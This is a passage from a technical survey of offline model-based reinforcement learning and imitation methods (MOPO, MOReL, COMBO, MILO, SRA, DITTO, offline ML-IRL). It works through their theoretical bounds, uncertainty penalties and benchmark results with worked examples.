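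The average is over the policy's occupancy measure in the model. Since V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), g can't be larger than ε(s, a)/(1 − γ), where ε(s, a) is the total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state. This gives the simulation bound:

|Ĵ − J| ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² · average of ε(s, a)

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. It appears twice because the model can err at each of those steps, and each error can change the rewards at all later steps. Behavior cloning's bound is quadratic for the same two reasons. The constant is 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 allows a gap of 99 when the largest possible return is 100.

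In the sand example, suppose the model predicts that moving out of A succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, and is otherwise correct. The best policy's return from A is 8.78 in reality and 8.63 in the model, a gap of 0.15. In the model, the policy spends about 14% of its discounted time on the mispredicted state-action pair, so the average error is 0.014 and the bound is about 1.2. The bound is loose because it allows for a wrong prediction that loses the entire remaining return, whereas an agent that stays in A can try again at the next step.

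For a policy to be safe, the model only has to be accurate on the state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model. This suggests discouraging the policy from visiting pairs where the model has large errors.

### MOPO: subtracting the estimated error

Suppose we had an estimate u(s, a) that was never smaller than the true error ε(s, a). MOPO trains the policy in the model on the penalized reward

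r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

With λ = γ/(1 − γ), the simulation bound guarantees that a policy's penalized return in the model never exceeds its real return. Yu, Thomas and colleagues also prove that, for any other policy π, the real return of the policy with the best penalized return is lower than π's by at most 2λ times the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model. The factor of 2 arises because the penalty lowers π's score by λ times this sum, and the model may underestimate π's real return by up to the same amount.

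If the dataset has partial coverage and u is small on the expert's state-action pairs, the learned policy should do nearly as well as the expert.

In practice, MOPO works as follows:

1. It trains an ensemble of seven neural networks on the recorded transitions, each from a different random starting point. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward, with a mean and a variance for every component.
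2. It starts short rollouts from recorded states. The current policy chooses the actions, and one of the better networks supplies the next state.
3. It subtracts λu from each predicted reward. Here u is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts.
4. It updates the policy with soft actor-critic on a mixture of recorded and generated transitions, then returns to step 2.

This u has no guarantee of exceeding the true error, so Yu, Thomas and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

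MOPO did best on varied data. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, it scored 67.5, compared with 49.8 for MBPO and 11.8 for behavior cloning. But on Hopper's medium-expert dataset, it scored 23.7, compared with 111.9 for behavior cloning. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance when the dataset contains it, which is a worrying weakness for imitation.

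### MOReL: ending the rollout

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. Known pairs keep their predicted transitions and ordinary rewards. An unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a large negative reward at every step.

MOReL trains four networks to predict the next state, and classifies a state-action pair as unknown if the largest distance between any two of their predictions exceeds a threshold.

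The loss from this caution depends on how soon a good policy would take an unknown action. In Kidambi and colleagues' bound, the relevant term is proportional to the expected value of γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor and T is the time at which the optimal policy first takes such an action. With γ = 0.99, γᵀ is 0.37 if T is 100 steps and 0.007 if T is 500.

A policy in MOPO can cross a short uncertain stretch, incur the penalty and return to familiar states. MOReL ends the rollout once uncertainty passes a threshold, which prevents such crossings but also stops the policy from exploiting high rewards that the model wrongly predicts beyond that point. In Kidambi and colleagues' experiments, performance rose almost steadily with MOReL but collapsed with the unpenalized model, and MOReL's modeled return never substantially exceeded the real one.

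Although MOReL is conservative, its scores still depended on the quality of its data. It scored 3,642 on Hopper and 3,663 on the four-legged Ant with data from a partly trained policy, but 2,354 and 1,001 with the same amount of data from a random policy.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in unreliable regions, but gives zero reward afterwards instead of a large negative one. The zero reward deters the policy from entering these regions only where it could otherwise have earned positive rewards.

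### COMBO: lowering values without estimating uncertainty

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argue that uncertainty estimates from neural networks are too unreliable to build on. Their algorithm changes how the agent learns its Q-values. To the usual training loss it adds

β · [ average Q on model rollouts − average Q on recorded pairs ]

Minimizing this term lowers Q-values on state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model and raises them on pairs in the dataset. The weight β sets the strength of both effects. COMBO extends conservative Q-learning, which applies a similar penalty without a model. CLARE later applies a similar idea to a learned reward.

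For a finite set of state-action pairs, each update lowers Q(s, a) by

β · (ρ(s, a) − D(s, a)) / m(s, a)

where ρ is the pair's share of the rollouts, D its share of the dataset, and m its share of the mixture used for training. Suppose a pair makes up 10% of the rollouts and 2% of the dataset, and training draws equally on both. Then m is 6%, and the update lowers Q by 1.33β. With the two shares reversed, it raises Q by the same amount. The adjustment depends only on these frequencies, so COMBO also lowers the value of a rare pair whose outcome the model predicts perfectly.

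In the jumping task, COMBO scored 5,309, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. Yu, Kumar and colleagues also trained a robot arm to close a door using recordings of policies trained to open it. COMBO succeeded in 98% of trials, MOPO in 66% and MOReL in 43%. On the standard D4RL tasks, the differences between COMBO and MOReL were less consistent:

| Dataset | Behavior cloning | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
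|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 | 89.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 23.7 | 108.7 | 111.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 6.6 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 35.8 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 90.0 |

These scores come from separate papers, and MOReL used a later version of the benchmark with better data, so small differences mean little.

### Predicted noise and disagreement

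MOPO and MOReL both use an ensemble, but MOPO measures the variance that the networks predict, while MOReL measures how much the networks disagree. Predicted variance is meant to capture randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty), and disagreement is meant to capture a lack of data (epistemic uncertainty).

In the sand example, moving from A fails one time in five. After 10,000 examples, a network has learned the probabilities almost exactly but still predicts a spread of outcomes. MOPO's u would penalize this harmless randomness, while MOReL would treat the state-action pair as known because the networks' average predictions would agree. The problem hardly arises in the usual benchmarks because MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so any variance a network predicts there comes from an imperfect fit to the data.

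Disagreement can fail too. Networks with the same design and the same data may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

A third measure, the ensemble variance, combines the two by adding the average predicted variance to the variance of the predicted means. If two networks predict positions of 1 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ensemble variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and its square root is about 1.1. For the same predictions, MOPO's measure is 0.5 and MOReL's is 2. Some recent methods combine MOPO's penalty with disagreement. For example, *MOBODY* (2025) subtracts the largest standard deviation among seven networks' predictions of any state variable.

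### How well the estimates match real errors

An uncertainty estimate is well calibrated if its size matches the actual errors. Yu, Kumar and colleagues found that MOPO's estimate predicted the true model error poorly in the jumping and angled-running tasks.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a broader test. They first trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured their errors on others. They then trained policies in the models without a penalty and picked the five whose returns the models overestimated most. By replaying each modeled step in the simulator, they obtained the true error exactly where a policy exploits the model. The table gives the rank correlation between estimate and error, where 1 means that the two always rise together:

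| Estimate | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Combined standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The combined measure did best by a small margin. All three became less reliable on HalfCheetah under exploitation, which is when a penalty matters most. Even a high rank correlation would not be enough to satisfy MOPO's theory, which requires the estimate to exceed the error at every state-action pair.

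The estimates were better at detecting unusually large errors. Given one step from the worst 10% and one ordinary step, the combined measure was higher for the bad step about 90% of the time. It was less accurate (79%) at identifying the steps farthest from the training data. Lu and colleagues think this may be an advantage, because a model can be correct far from its data and a good penalty would let the policy go there.

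They also found that errors often come in brief spikes, after which a rollout can return to realistic states. Rollouts can therefore be much longer than MOPO's one to five steps if the penalty is strong enough. With 20-step rollouts, the combined measure, and an automatically adjusted penalty weight, the average D4RL score was 43% higher than MOPO's. Tuning for each dataset raised scores further. On Hopper's medium-expert data, a penalty weight of about 39 and 43-step rollouts raised the score with MOPO's own noise measure from 24.9 to 105.8, so MOPO's failure on that dataset was largely due to its settings. But researchers often choose such settings by testing policies in the real environment, which, as Yu, Kumar and colleagues point out, defeats the purpose of learning offline.

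*Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) provides more positive evidence, reporting that an ensemble's uncertainty was well calibrated in its own experiments. This finding is based on how its algorithm responded to models of different quality.

### Choosing a model and repairing it

Training produces many candidate models, and the usual way to choose one is by its prediction error on held-out data. Yang, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection*, show how badly this can go. They took 150 models per task from MOPO's training on medium data and compared the real returns of the resulting policies:

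| Choice of model | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 150 | 2,073 | 4,002 | 6,607 |
| Lowest held-out error | 821 | 39 | 5,978 |
| Highest estimated return from recorded data | 495 | 3,618 | 4,355 |

Held-out data come from the same policies as the training data, so held-out error is a poor measure of a dynamics model's error on states and actions those policies rarely reach. In Walker2d, the model with the lowest held-out error produced an almost worthless policy.

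Yang and colleagues' method, BOMS, uses a small amount of real experience to choose among dynamics models. In each round, it trains a policy in one model, runs the policy for five real episodes and records the return. It then estimates the other models' returns, assuming that models with similar predictions lead to similar returns, and next tries a model whose estimated return is high or uncertain. On nine MuJoCo datasets, the chosen model fell short of the best one by an average of 28% after five rounds and 16% after 20, compared with 47% when choosing by held-out error. Five rounds used real experience equal to at most 2.5% of the training data. The gains were uneven, and on Walker2d's medium-expert data BOMS still fell 74% short. It also runs untested policies in the real environment, so a dangerous task would need separate safety measures.

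A better model may not be enough if the algorithm that trains the policy is weak. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that model-based methods performed poorly outside the walking and running tasks, partly because researchers had tuned the methods' settings too closely to those tasks. A method that combined MOPO's dynamics model with a newer policy-training algorithm, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior, beat the other model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

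An agent can also use its dynamics model after training. In *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026) simulate short rollouts from the agent's current state before each action and adjust the policy to improve the predicted return. This consistently improved on strong offline methods in D4RL but required much more computation per step.

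Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to repair the model itself. In their method, RENEW, a judge compares two imagined transitions and chooses the more physically realistic one. RENEW then adjusts the model to give that transition a higher probability. The judge has to compare realism because a judge comparing task performance might prefer an agent that walked through a wall. The comparisons are mostly about states where the predictions of an ensemble's networks differ, so RENEW may miss errors that all the networks share.

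In a 10 × 10 maze, 1,600 such judgments raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number on randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. In a 20 × 20 maze, RENEW reached 94.9%. The judge was a program with access to the true dynamics, not a person. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but did not test whether a policy trained in the repaired model would still exploit the model's remaining errors, for example by walking through a wall.

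## MILO: imitating the expert inside a penalized model

MOPO, MOReL and COMBO all rely on recorded rewards, which an imitator does not have. MILO (Model-based Imitation Learning from Offline data), by Chang and colleagues, uses expert demonstrations instead. It trains a policy inside a dynamics model to behave like the expert, and penalizes the policy for entering regions where the model is uncertain.

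The expert may act partly at random and need not be optimal. MILO also needs diverse data from the same task, but the data don't have to include rewards.

### The objective

Chang and colleagues work with costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so lower is better. After fitting a dynamics model to the diverse data, MILO solves

min over π { max over f [ average of f + b on the learner's pairs in the model − average of f on the expert's pairs ] }

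Here f is a candidate cost function from a fixed class, and b is the penalty. For a given policy, the inner step finds the f for which the learner's average cost most exceeds the expert's. If every f gives the two nearly the same average cost, only the penalty is left to reduce. The problem closely resembles maximum-entropy IRL without the entropy bonus, but MILO keeps the policy and discards f.

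The penalty depends on σ(s, a), an upper bound on the model's error for a state-action pair. Chang and colleagues measure this error without the factor ½, so it can't exceed 2. They set

b(s, a) = H · min(σ(s, a), 2)

The factor H accounts for an error's effect on later costs, as λ does in MOPO's theory. With finitely many states, σ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the state-action pair occurs in the diverse data. In continuous spaces, where the same pair almost never occurs twice, σ depends on how much data lies in similar feature directions.

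### Why it is enough to cover the expert

The proof compares the learned policy with the expert in three steps. First, as in MOPO's theory, the penalty is large enough that a policy's penalized cost in the model is never below its real cost. Second, the learned policy minimizes the objective, so it does at least as well on it as the expert's policy. Third, the expert's penalized cost in the model can exceed its real cost only because of errors and penalties that arise at state-action pairs the expert visits in the real environment.

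With probability at least 1 − 2δ, according to Chang and colleagues, the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

8H² · average of min(σ, 1) on the expert's pairs + 2H · √( log(2|F|/δ) / (2n) )

where |F| is the number of candidate cost functions and n is the number of expert pairs.

The first term measures how well the diverse data cover the expert. In the sand example, the 1,000 recorded transitions included 100 of moving in A and 220 of staying in B. If σ is 1/√N, its average over the expert's pairs is 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.067, or about 0.071. Four times as much data would halve this average. Moving in B never occurs in the data, so its σ is as large as possible. This adds nothing to the average because the expert never moves in B. If the recordings of staying in B were missing instead, the pair with 88% of the weight would keep the maximum σ however much other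 data the engineers collected.

The second term comes from estimating the expert's average cost from a limited sample, and diverse data can't reduce it. With a horizon of 100 steps, a million candidate cost functions and δ = 0.05, it is about 59 for 100 expert pairs, 19 for 1,000 and 6 for 10,000. The term grows linearly with the horizon. Chang and colleagues contrast this with a quadratic bound for behavior cloning (BC), although BC with the logarithmic loss can avoid the quadratic rate under the conditions described earlier.

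The H² in the first term should also be H³. Each simulated step can cost 1 plus a penalty of 2H, so the total from any state onward can reach H(2H + 1). Chang and colleagues give this figure in their proof but keep only 2H + 1 in the next line. The extra factor of H arises because a wrong prediction can carry the simulated expert into uncovered states, where it incurs the large penalty at every later step. Capping the predicted future cost at H, which the real future cost cannot exceed, would bring the rate back to H². In either form, the bound depends on σ only at the expert's pairs.

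### How large the penalty is

Suppose σ is exactly 1/√N, up to its cap of 2, and a drive lasts 100 steps:

| Recordings of the pair | σ | Penalty b |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0 | 2 | 200 |

Since ordinary costs lie between 0 and 1, a pair with 400 recordings still has a penalty five times the largest possible cost.

This affects whether the car from the earlier example learns to return to its lane. Let f be 1 for each step outside the lane and 0 for each step inside. Driving along the verge and driving in the lane each have 10,000 recordings, so both have a penalty of 1 per step. Let b be the penalty for steering back, which takes one step. With k steps left, staying on the verge costs 2k. Returning costs 1 + b for the steering step and 1 for each of the k − 1 steps in the lane, a total of b + k, so it is cheaper only if k is greater than b.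 With 400 recordings of steering back, the car should return if more than 5 steps remain. With 4 recordings, it should return only if more than 50 remain, and with none it should stay on the verge for the rest of the drive.

The bound is just as demanding. Even in its H² form, keeping the first term below 10 out of a possible 100 requires an average σ of 0.000125, or about 64 million recordings of each state-action pair the expert uses. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding which data to collect than for estimating how much is needed.

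### The practical version

For their experiments, Chang and colleagues set b to the disagreement among four networks, measured as in MOReL. The policy then minimizes

(1 − λ) · f(s, a) + λ · b(s, a)

The weight λ ranged from 0.0000001 on Walker2d to 0.0005 on Humanoid. Because f and b have different units, a small λ does not necessarily mean a weak penalty. But λ was the only setting Chang and colleagues varied between tasks, and a 5,000-fold range is little help to someone choosing λ for a new robot with no safe way to test it.

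The cost function f is a weighted sum of random nonlinear features of the state and action. The best weights are proportional to the learner's average features minus the expert's, so MILO can calculate them directly instead of training a classifier as GAIL does. These weights assign high cost to state-action pairs typical of the learner and low cost to pairs typical of the expert. MILO then improves the policy on simulated rollouts and repeats both steps.

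Chang and colleagues also added the BC loss on the expert's pairs, with a weight of 0.1. For a deterministic expert, this narrows the search without excluding the expert's policy. The guarantee does not apply to this version, because nothing ensures that the scaled disagreement exceeds the harm from a wrong prediction.

### Results on five MuJoCo tasks

Chang and colleagues tested MILO in 500-step episodes, with one million diverse transitions per task and very few expert pairs (100 for Humanoid). They then repeated the test with data from a policy about half as good, and with data from a random policy. The table gives MILO's return as a share of the expert's, averaged over five runs:

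| Task | Return of original behavior policy | MILO, original data | MILO, weaker policy's data | MILO, random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25% | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 45% | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 66% | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 40% | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 46% | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

On the original data, MILO came close to the expert on three of the five tasks and beat all its competitors on all five: BC on the expert pairs, BC on both datasets, and ValueDICE, which matches the expert's occupancy measure without a dynamics model. Adding the diverse data helped BC, but BC copies bad actions as readily as good ones. MILO also matched the expert on the other two tasks, Walker2d and Humanoid, when Chang and colleagues supplied as many expert pairs as one full trajectory contains.

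The results with weaker data broadly support the theory, although Chang and colleagues used the behavior policy's return as a crude stand-in for coverage. Halving that return barely affected MILO's performance on Ant but ruined it on HalfCheetah, perhaps because a slow Ant still passes through many of the expert's states and a slow HalfCheetah does not. Results on poor data also varied widely between runs, with a spread of 0.33 around a score of 0.66 on Hopper and 0.52 around 0.21 on Ant.

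Chang and colleagues tested the penalty by setting it to zero on Hopper and Walker2d. Training became less stable and final performance was generally worse. This is evidence that the penalty helps, but it comes from only two tasks.

A larger reservation is that Chang and colleagues deliberately made the expert data scarce. They note that BC can imitate the expert on MuJoCo tasks from a single complete trajectory, so they made the problem harder by drawing isolated state-action pairs at random from a pool of 100 expert trajectories. A hundred such pairs may come from dozens of different runs, whereas a person who records very little usually has a few continuous stretches of behavior. MILO matched or nearly matched the expert on all five tasks when given one complete trajectory, but as they note, BC can also do well in that setting.

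BC does not always perform well, even with complete trajectories. In *Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation*, Shao and Guo (2024) trained BC on five expert trajectories per task from D4RL. On a scale where the expert scores 100, BC scored 99.1 on Walker2d but only 13.3 on HalfCheetah. MILO, which also used medium-quality data, scored 67.9 on Walker2d and 41.9 on HalfCheetah, so using a dynamics model can improve on BC in one task and do worse in another.

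### Working backward from the expert's states

Shao and Guo argue that MILO provides too little training signal in states far from the demonstrations. In a maze, their MILO agent reached the goal when it started near the expert's paths but got almost no reward from most other starting points. Rollouts that start far from the expert's paths tend to stay far away, where comparing them with the expert's behavior does little to show which action is better.

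SRA (Self-paced Reverse Augmentation) trains a model to predict the previous state from an action and the state that followed it. A rollout starts at a state the expert visited and runs backward for five steps. In forward order, these steps lead from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one. In driving, for example, the model might start with a car in its lane, take "steer left" as the last action, and predict that the car was previously on the right-hand verge, which creates an artificial example of recovery.

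SRA then assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's pairs and 0 to everything else, and trains a policy with an existing offline RL algorithm. With γ = 0.9, staying on the expert's pairs forever earns a discounted return of 10. Starting from a state three steps away earns 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3, so training favors actions that lead back to the expert's pairs, even though no expert demonstrated how to get back.

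As training continues, SRA also starts rollouts from other states where the policy has become confident, which extends the paths. It samples states more often if the policy is still unsure there. This gradual expansion mattered most in the largest maze, where the score fell from 150 to 92 without it.

Shao and Guo compared the methods using five expert trajectories per task. The mazes also came with recordings of trips to random goals, and the walking and running tasks with medium-quality data. The fourth column shows the same 1-and-0 rewards without the reverse model:

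| Task | BC | MILO | Rewards only | SRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 100 | 75.0 | 64.9 | 155 |
| Medium maze | 44.6 | 47.9 | 83.0 | 147 |
| Large maze | 15.5 | 51.2 | 108 | 150 |
| Hopper | 72.9 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 90.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.3 | 41.9 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| Walker2d | 99.1 | 67.9 | 97.6 | 101 |
| Ant | 51.3 | 92.0 | 87.3 | 88.9 |

In the two larger mazes, the simple rewards already beat MILO, and the reverse model added another 40 to 65 points. The reverse model mattered much less on the walking and running tasks, except on Hopper. MILO stayed slightly ahead on Ant, and its lead there grew with medium-expert data, where it scored 115 against 94. Shao and Guo did little tuning, which may have hurt MILO, because its penalty weight varied a lot between tasks in the original experiments.

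Shao and Guo note that researchers first used reverse models in online RL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (2021) brought them to offline RL with known rewards as a form of conservatism, because every imagined path ends inside the dataset. This stops a policy from pursuing imaginary rewards outside the dataset. However, a reverse model can still generate an impossible path, such as one through a wall, and SRA has no uncertainty penalty to discourage the policy from following it.

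### Matching the expert's path in latent space

MILO's experiments used compact measurements such as joint angles and speeds. Comparing states directly is harder with camera images, since two almost identical situations can differ in thousands of pixels. *DITTO* (DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues, 2023) compares states in the latent space of a world model, where each state is a short list of numbers that summarizes the observations so far.

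DITTO first trains the world model on recorded episodes and encodes the expert's demonstrations as sequences of latent states. A rollout begins at one of these states and runs for 15 steps inside the model. At each step, the learner's latent state z is compared with the expert's state zᴱ at the same moment, through the reward

r = (zᴱ · z) / max(‖zᴱ‖, ‖z‖)²

The reward is 1 if the two vectors are equal and 0 if they are at right angles. If they point the same way but one is twice as long, the reward is 0.5, whereas ordinary cosine similarity would give 1. A learner that drifts from the expert's path can earn more reward by returning to it within the 15 steps, so it practises recovering from its own mistakes.

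The proof in *DITTO* concerns a slightly different reward, which compares the learner with the nearest expert state from any time step. DeMoss and colleagues switched to comparing states at the same time step because searching all the expert's states is slow. With the simpler reward, however, a learner that does the right thing two steps late loses reward.

DITTO also has no uncertainty penalty. Its bound on the difference in return includes the model's largest error over all state-action pairs, so a large error in one remote region can make the guarantee useless. MILO's bound is unaffected by that error if the expert never visits the region. In practice, DITTO gets some protection from using short rollouts that begin at expert states, and DeMoss and colleagues suggest adding an uncertainty penalty.

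DeMoss and colleagues tested DITTO on five Atari games, with between 4 and 1,000 expert episodes. It matched or exceeded the expert's average score in every game. In two of them, Ms. Pac-Man and Q*bert, most of the other methods also reached the expert's level even with the fewest episodes, so those games are weak evidence for the value of latent matching. World models trained on 1,000 episodes from a much weaker player worked about as well as those trained on a strong player's. They think the two players covered similar parts of the games, which would fit MILO's theory that coverage matters more than skill in the diverse data.

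*LUMOS* (2025) extends latent matching to a robot arm that follows written instructions. *DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) replaces LUMOS's recurrent world model with a Transformer that accepts sharper images. Both use CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the arm attempts chains of five tasks, such as opening a drawer. When trained and tested in the same environment, DreamFormer completed an average of 2.52 tasks per chain and LUMOS 2.34. HULC, a BC method, completed more than either, at 2.64, but its average fell to 2.24 without a separate controller that works from the gripper's camera.

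The world model's advantage was clearer in an environment absent from the training data, where DreamFormer completed 1.30 tasks and HULC 0.67. Removing latent matching from a version of DreamFormer with weaker image augmentation lowered its single-environment score from 2.44 to 1.70. But these robots learned from about 24 hours of human-operated play, far more than a few demonstrations. GR-1, a BC method that first trains on a large collection of videos, completed 3.06 tasks in the unseen environment without practicing in a world model.

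## Offline ML-IRL: learning a reward with a conservative policy

MILO does not use its cost function after it has trained a policy. But an engineer who wants to know what the expert was trying to achieve, or to train a second policy on new data, needs a reward function. Offline ML-IRL (ML stands for maximum likelihood), which Zeng and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, learns one. Like MILO, it trains its policy in a penalized dynamics model, and it uses the same kinds of data.

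### Two nested problems

Offline ML-IRL looks for the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable, assuming that the expert plans cautiously inside the dynamics model. The upper level chooses the reward r:

max over r { expected sum of γᵗ · log π(aₜ | sₜ) on the expert's trajectories }

The lower level computes the policy π for that reward:

max over π { expected sum of γᵗ · [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + U(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ)) ] on rollouts in the model }

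H is the entropy of the policy's choice in a state. U is the penalty, which becomes more negative as the model's uncertainty increases.

The upper-level objective is the logarithmic loss of behavior cloning (BC) with the sign reversed and later steps discounted. BC can learn any policy its network can represent, including one that drives well in the lane but turns the wrong way on the verge, where there are no demonstrations to rule this out. Offline ML-IRL, by contrast, is limited to policies that are optimal in the penalized model for some reward. If that reward is high in the lane and the model correctly predicts the effect of steering, the policy will steer back from the verge.

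Offline ML-IRL builds on ML-IRL, an online algorithm that is itself based on maximum-entropy IRL. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) introduced ML-IRL in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* and proved that it leads to the same policy as maximum-entropy IRL when the reward is linear in its features. The offline version takes its rollouts from the dynamics model instead of the real environment, and adds U.

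### Splitting the likelihood

The expert acted in the real environment, but the lower level finds the best policy for the model. To separate the two, Zeng and colleagues start from the softmax form of the policy, which gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + U(s, a) + γ · average V(s′) under the model

Suppose first that the model is perfect. Along an expert trajectory, the future value in Q at one step cancels, on average, the −V of the next step. Only the rewards, the penalties and the value of the starting state remain. If the model is imperfect, each cancellation leaves a remainder, and the log-likelihood L becomes

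L = L̂ + γ/(1 − γ) · average of [ average V(s′) under the model − average V(s′) in reality ]

L̂ = expert's expected total of r + U − average V(s₀)

The outer average in the first line is over the expert's state-action pairs, and the total in the second is discounted. L̂ is called the surrogate. An algorithm can maximize it because its first part requires only the demonstrations and its second part only the model. Offline ML-IRL ignores the remainder, which depends on the unknown real transition probabilities.

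Ignoring it is safe if the remainder is small, and only the model's errors on the expert's pairs affect its size. Like MILO, the method therefore needs partial coverage. Zeng and colleagues show that |L − L̂| is at most

γ/(1 − γ)² · (Cᵣ + Cᵤ + log|A|) · average model error on the expert's pairs

where Cᵣ and Cᵤ are the largest sizes of the reward and the penalty, |A| is the number of actions, and the model error is the total variation distance without the factor ½.

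The sand example shows why the size of the reward matters. Suppose again that the model predicts a success rate of 0.7 for moving out of A, but the real rate is 0.8. Let the reward be k for staying in B and 0 otherwise, with no penalty. Once k reaches 10, the policy almost always chooses the expert's actions, so L is almost 0, its highest possible value. But the expert's real return from A is 8.78k, while the best return in the model is 8.63k, so the surrogate is about 0.15k, which is 1.5 for k = 10 and 15 for k = 100. Because this gap grows with k, an algorithm that maximizes the surrogate would keep raising the reward long after the likelihood had stopped improving. The theory avoids this by assuming a limit on the reward.

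Since V(s₀) is the highest total of reward, penalty and entropy that any policy can reach in the model, maximizing the surrogate is the same as solving

max over r { min over π [ expert's total of r + U − learner's total of r + U + H ] }

With r = −f and U = −b, this is MILO's objective plus an entropy bonus, with the order of the two optimizations reversed. The expert's total of U is a constant, so it doesn't affect the optimization.

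### Updating the reward and the policy

Let θ stand for the parameters of the reward function, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient of the surrogate is

expected sum of γᵗ · ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) on the expert's trajectories − the same sum on the policy's rollouts in the model

The second term is the gradient of V(s₀). A small increase in the reward of one pair raises V(s₀) by that increase times the policy's discounted number of visits to the pair. The policy also changes in response, but this has no first-order effect on V(s₀) because the policy was already optimal. If the reward has a separate value for each pair, the update is the same as in the earlier maximum-entropy example, except that the learner's visits now come from the model.

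U does not depend on θ, so it does not appear in the gradient. It affects the reward only by changing which states the learner visits.

Solving the lower level completely after every reward update would take too long, so Offline ML-IRL alternates between small improvements:

1. It trains an ensemble of networks on the diverse data and sets U according to the ensemble's uncertainty.
2. It runs MOPO in the model for 20 episodes, using the current reward, to improve the policy.
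3. It draws one expert trajectory from the demonstrations and one rollout of the policy from the model.
4. It takes a small step along the gradient estimated from these two trajectories, then returns to step 2.

The policy in step 3 is therefore not quite optimal for the current reward, which makes the gradient slightly wrong. Zeng and colleagues limit this error by changing the reward slowly, so that the policy can keep up.

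### What the guarantees assume

Zeng and colleagues prove that alternating in this way works if the reward's step size shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of iterations. Apart from an error in the Q-values, the average squared gradient and the average gap between the current policy's log-probabilities and the optimal ones then also shrink as 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of iterations halves both.

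The error in the Q-values does not shrink, and the bound on the policy multiplies it by 2 + 4γ/(1 − γ)², which is 362 for γ = 0.9 and about 39,600 for γ = 0.99. This error is also the maximum over all state-action pairs, including those that the diverse data barely cover. In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, a follow-up with some of the same authors, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call the corresponding assumption in ML-IRL intractable in practice. They also point out that the practical version, which takes a few soft actor-critic steps instead, has no convergence guarantee.

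A small gradient does not guarantee a good reward, because the algorithm may have stopped at a poor local optimum. Zeng and colleagues rule this out for rewards that are linear in known features. For any fixed policy, the max–min objective above is then linear in θ. The minimum of these linear functions over all policies is concave in θ, so any point with zero gradient is a global maximum.

Such a point may not exist. Suppose the only feature in the sand example is staying in B. The expert's discounted total for this feature is 8.78, and no policy in the faulty model can exceed 8.63. The gradient is therefore always at least 0.15, so the reward grows until something outside the objective stops it.

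The experiments use a neural-network reward, which the linear result does not cover. Zhang and colleagues extend global optimality to very wide two-layer networks, but they assume known transition probabilities and no penalty. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁸ steps to come within ε of the optimum, so halving ε requires 256 times as many steps.

The remaining guarantee concerns the amount of diverse data. Let Ω be the set of state-action pairs the expert visits, and |Sᴱ| the number of states it visits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the log-likelihood of the learned reward is within ε of the best possible if every pair in Ω has at least

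N = 4c² · |Sᴱ| · log(|Ω|/δ) · ( γC / ((1 − γ)ε) )²

recordings. Here C = (Cᵣ + Cᵤ + log|A|)/(1 − γ), and c = 1 + 1/√log(|Ω|/δ).

In the sand example, the expert visits two states and uses two state-action pairs. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, and a reward and penalty each at most 1 in size, reaching ε = 1 takes about 4 million recordings of each pair. This accuracy is modest, since it would still allow the expert to pick an action 80% of the time in every state and the learner only 59%.

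The formula also doesn't account for the number of demonstrations, only the number of transitions, because L averages over everything the expert might do rather than over the few recorded trajectories. MILO's bound includes a term for the sampling error from having few demonstrations.

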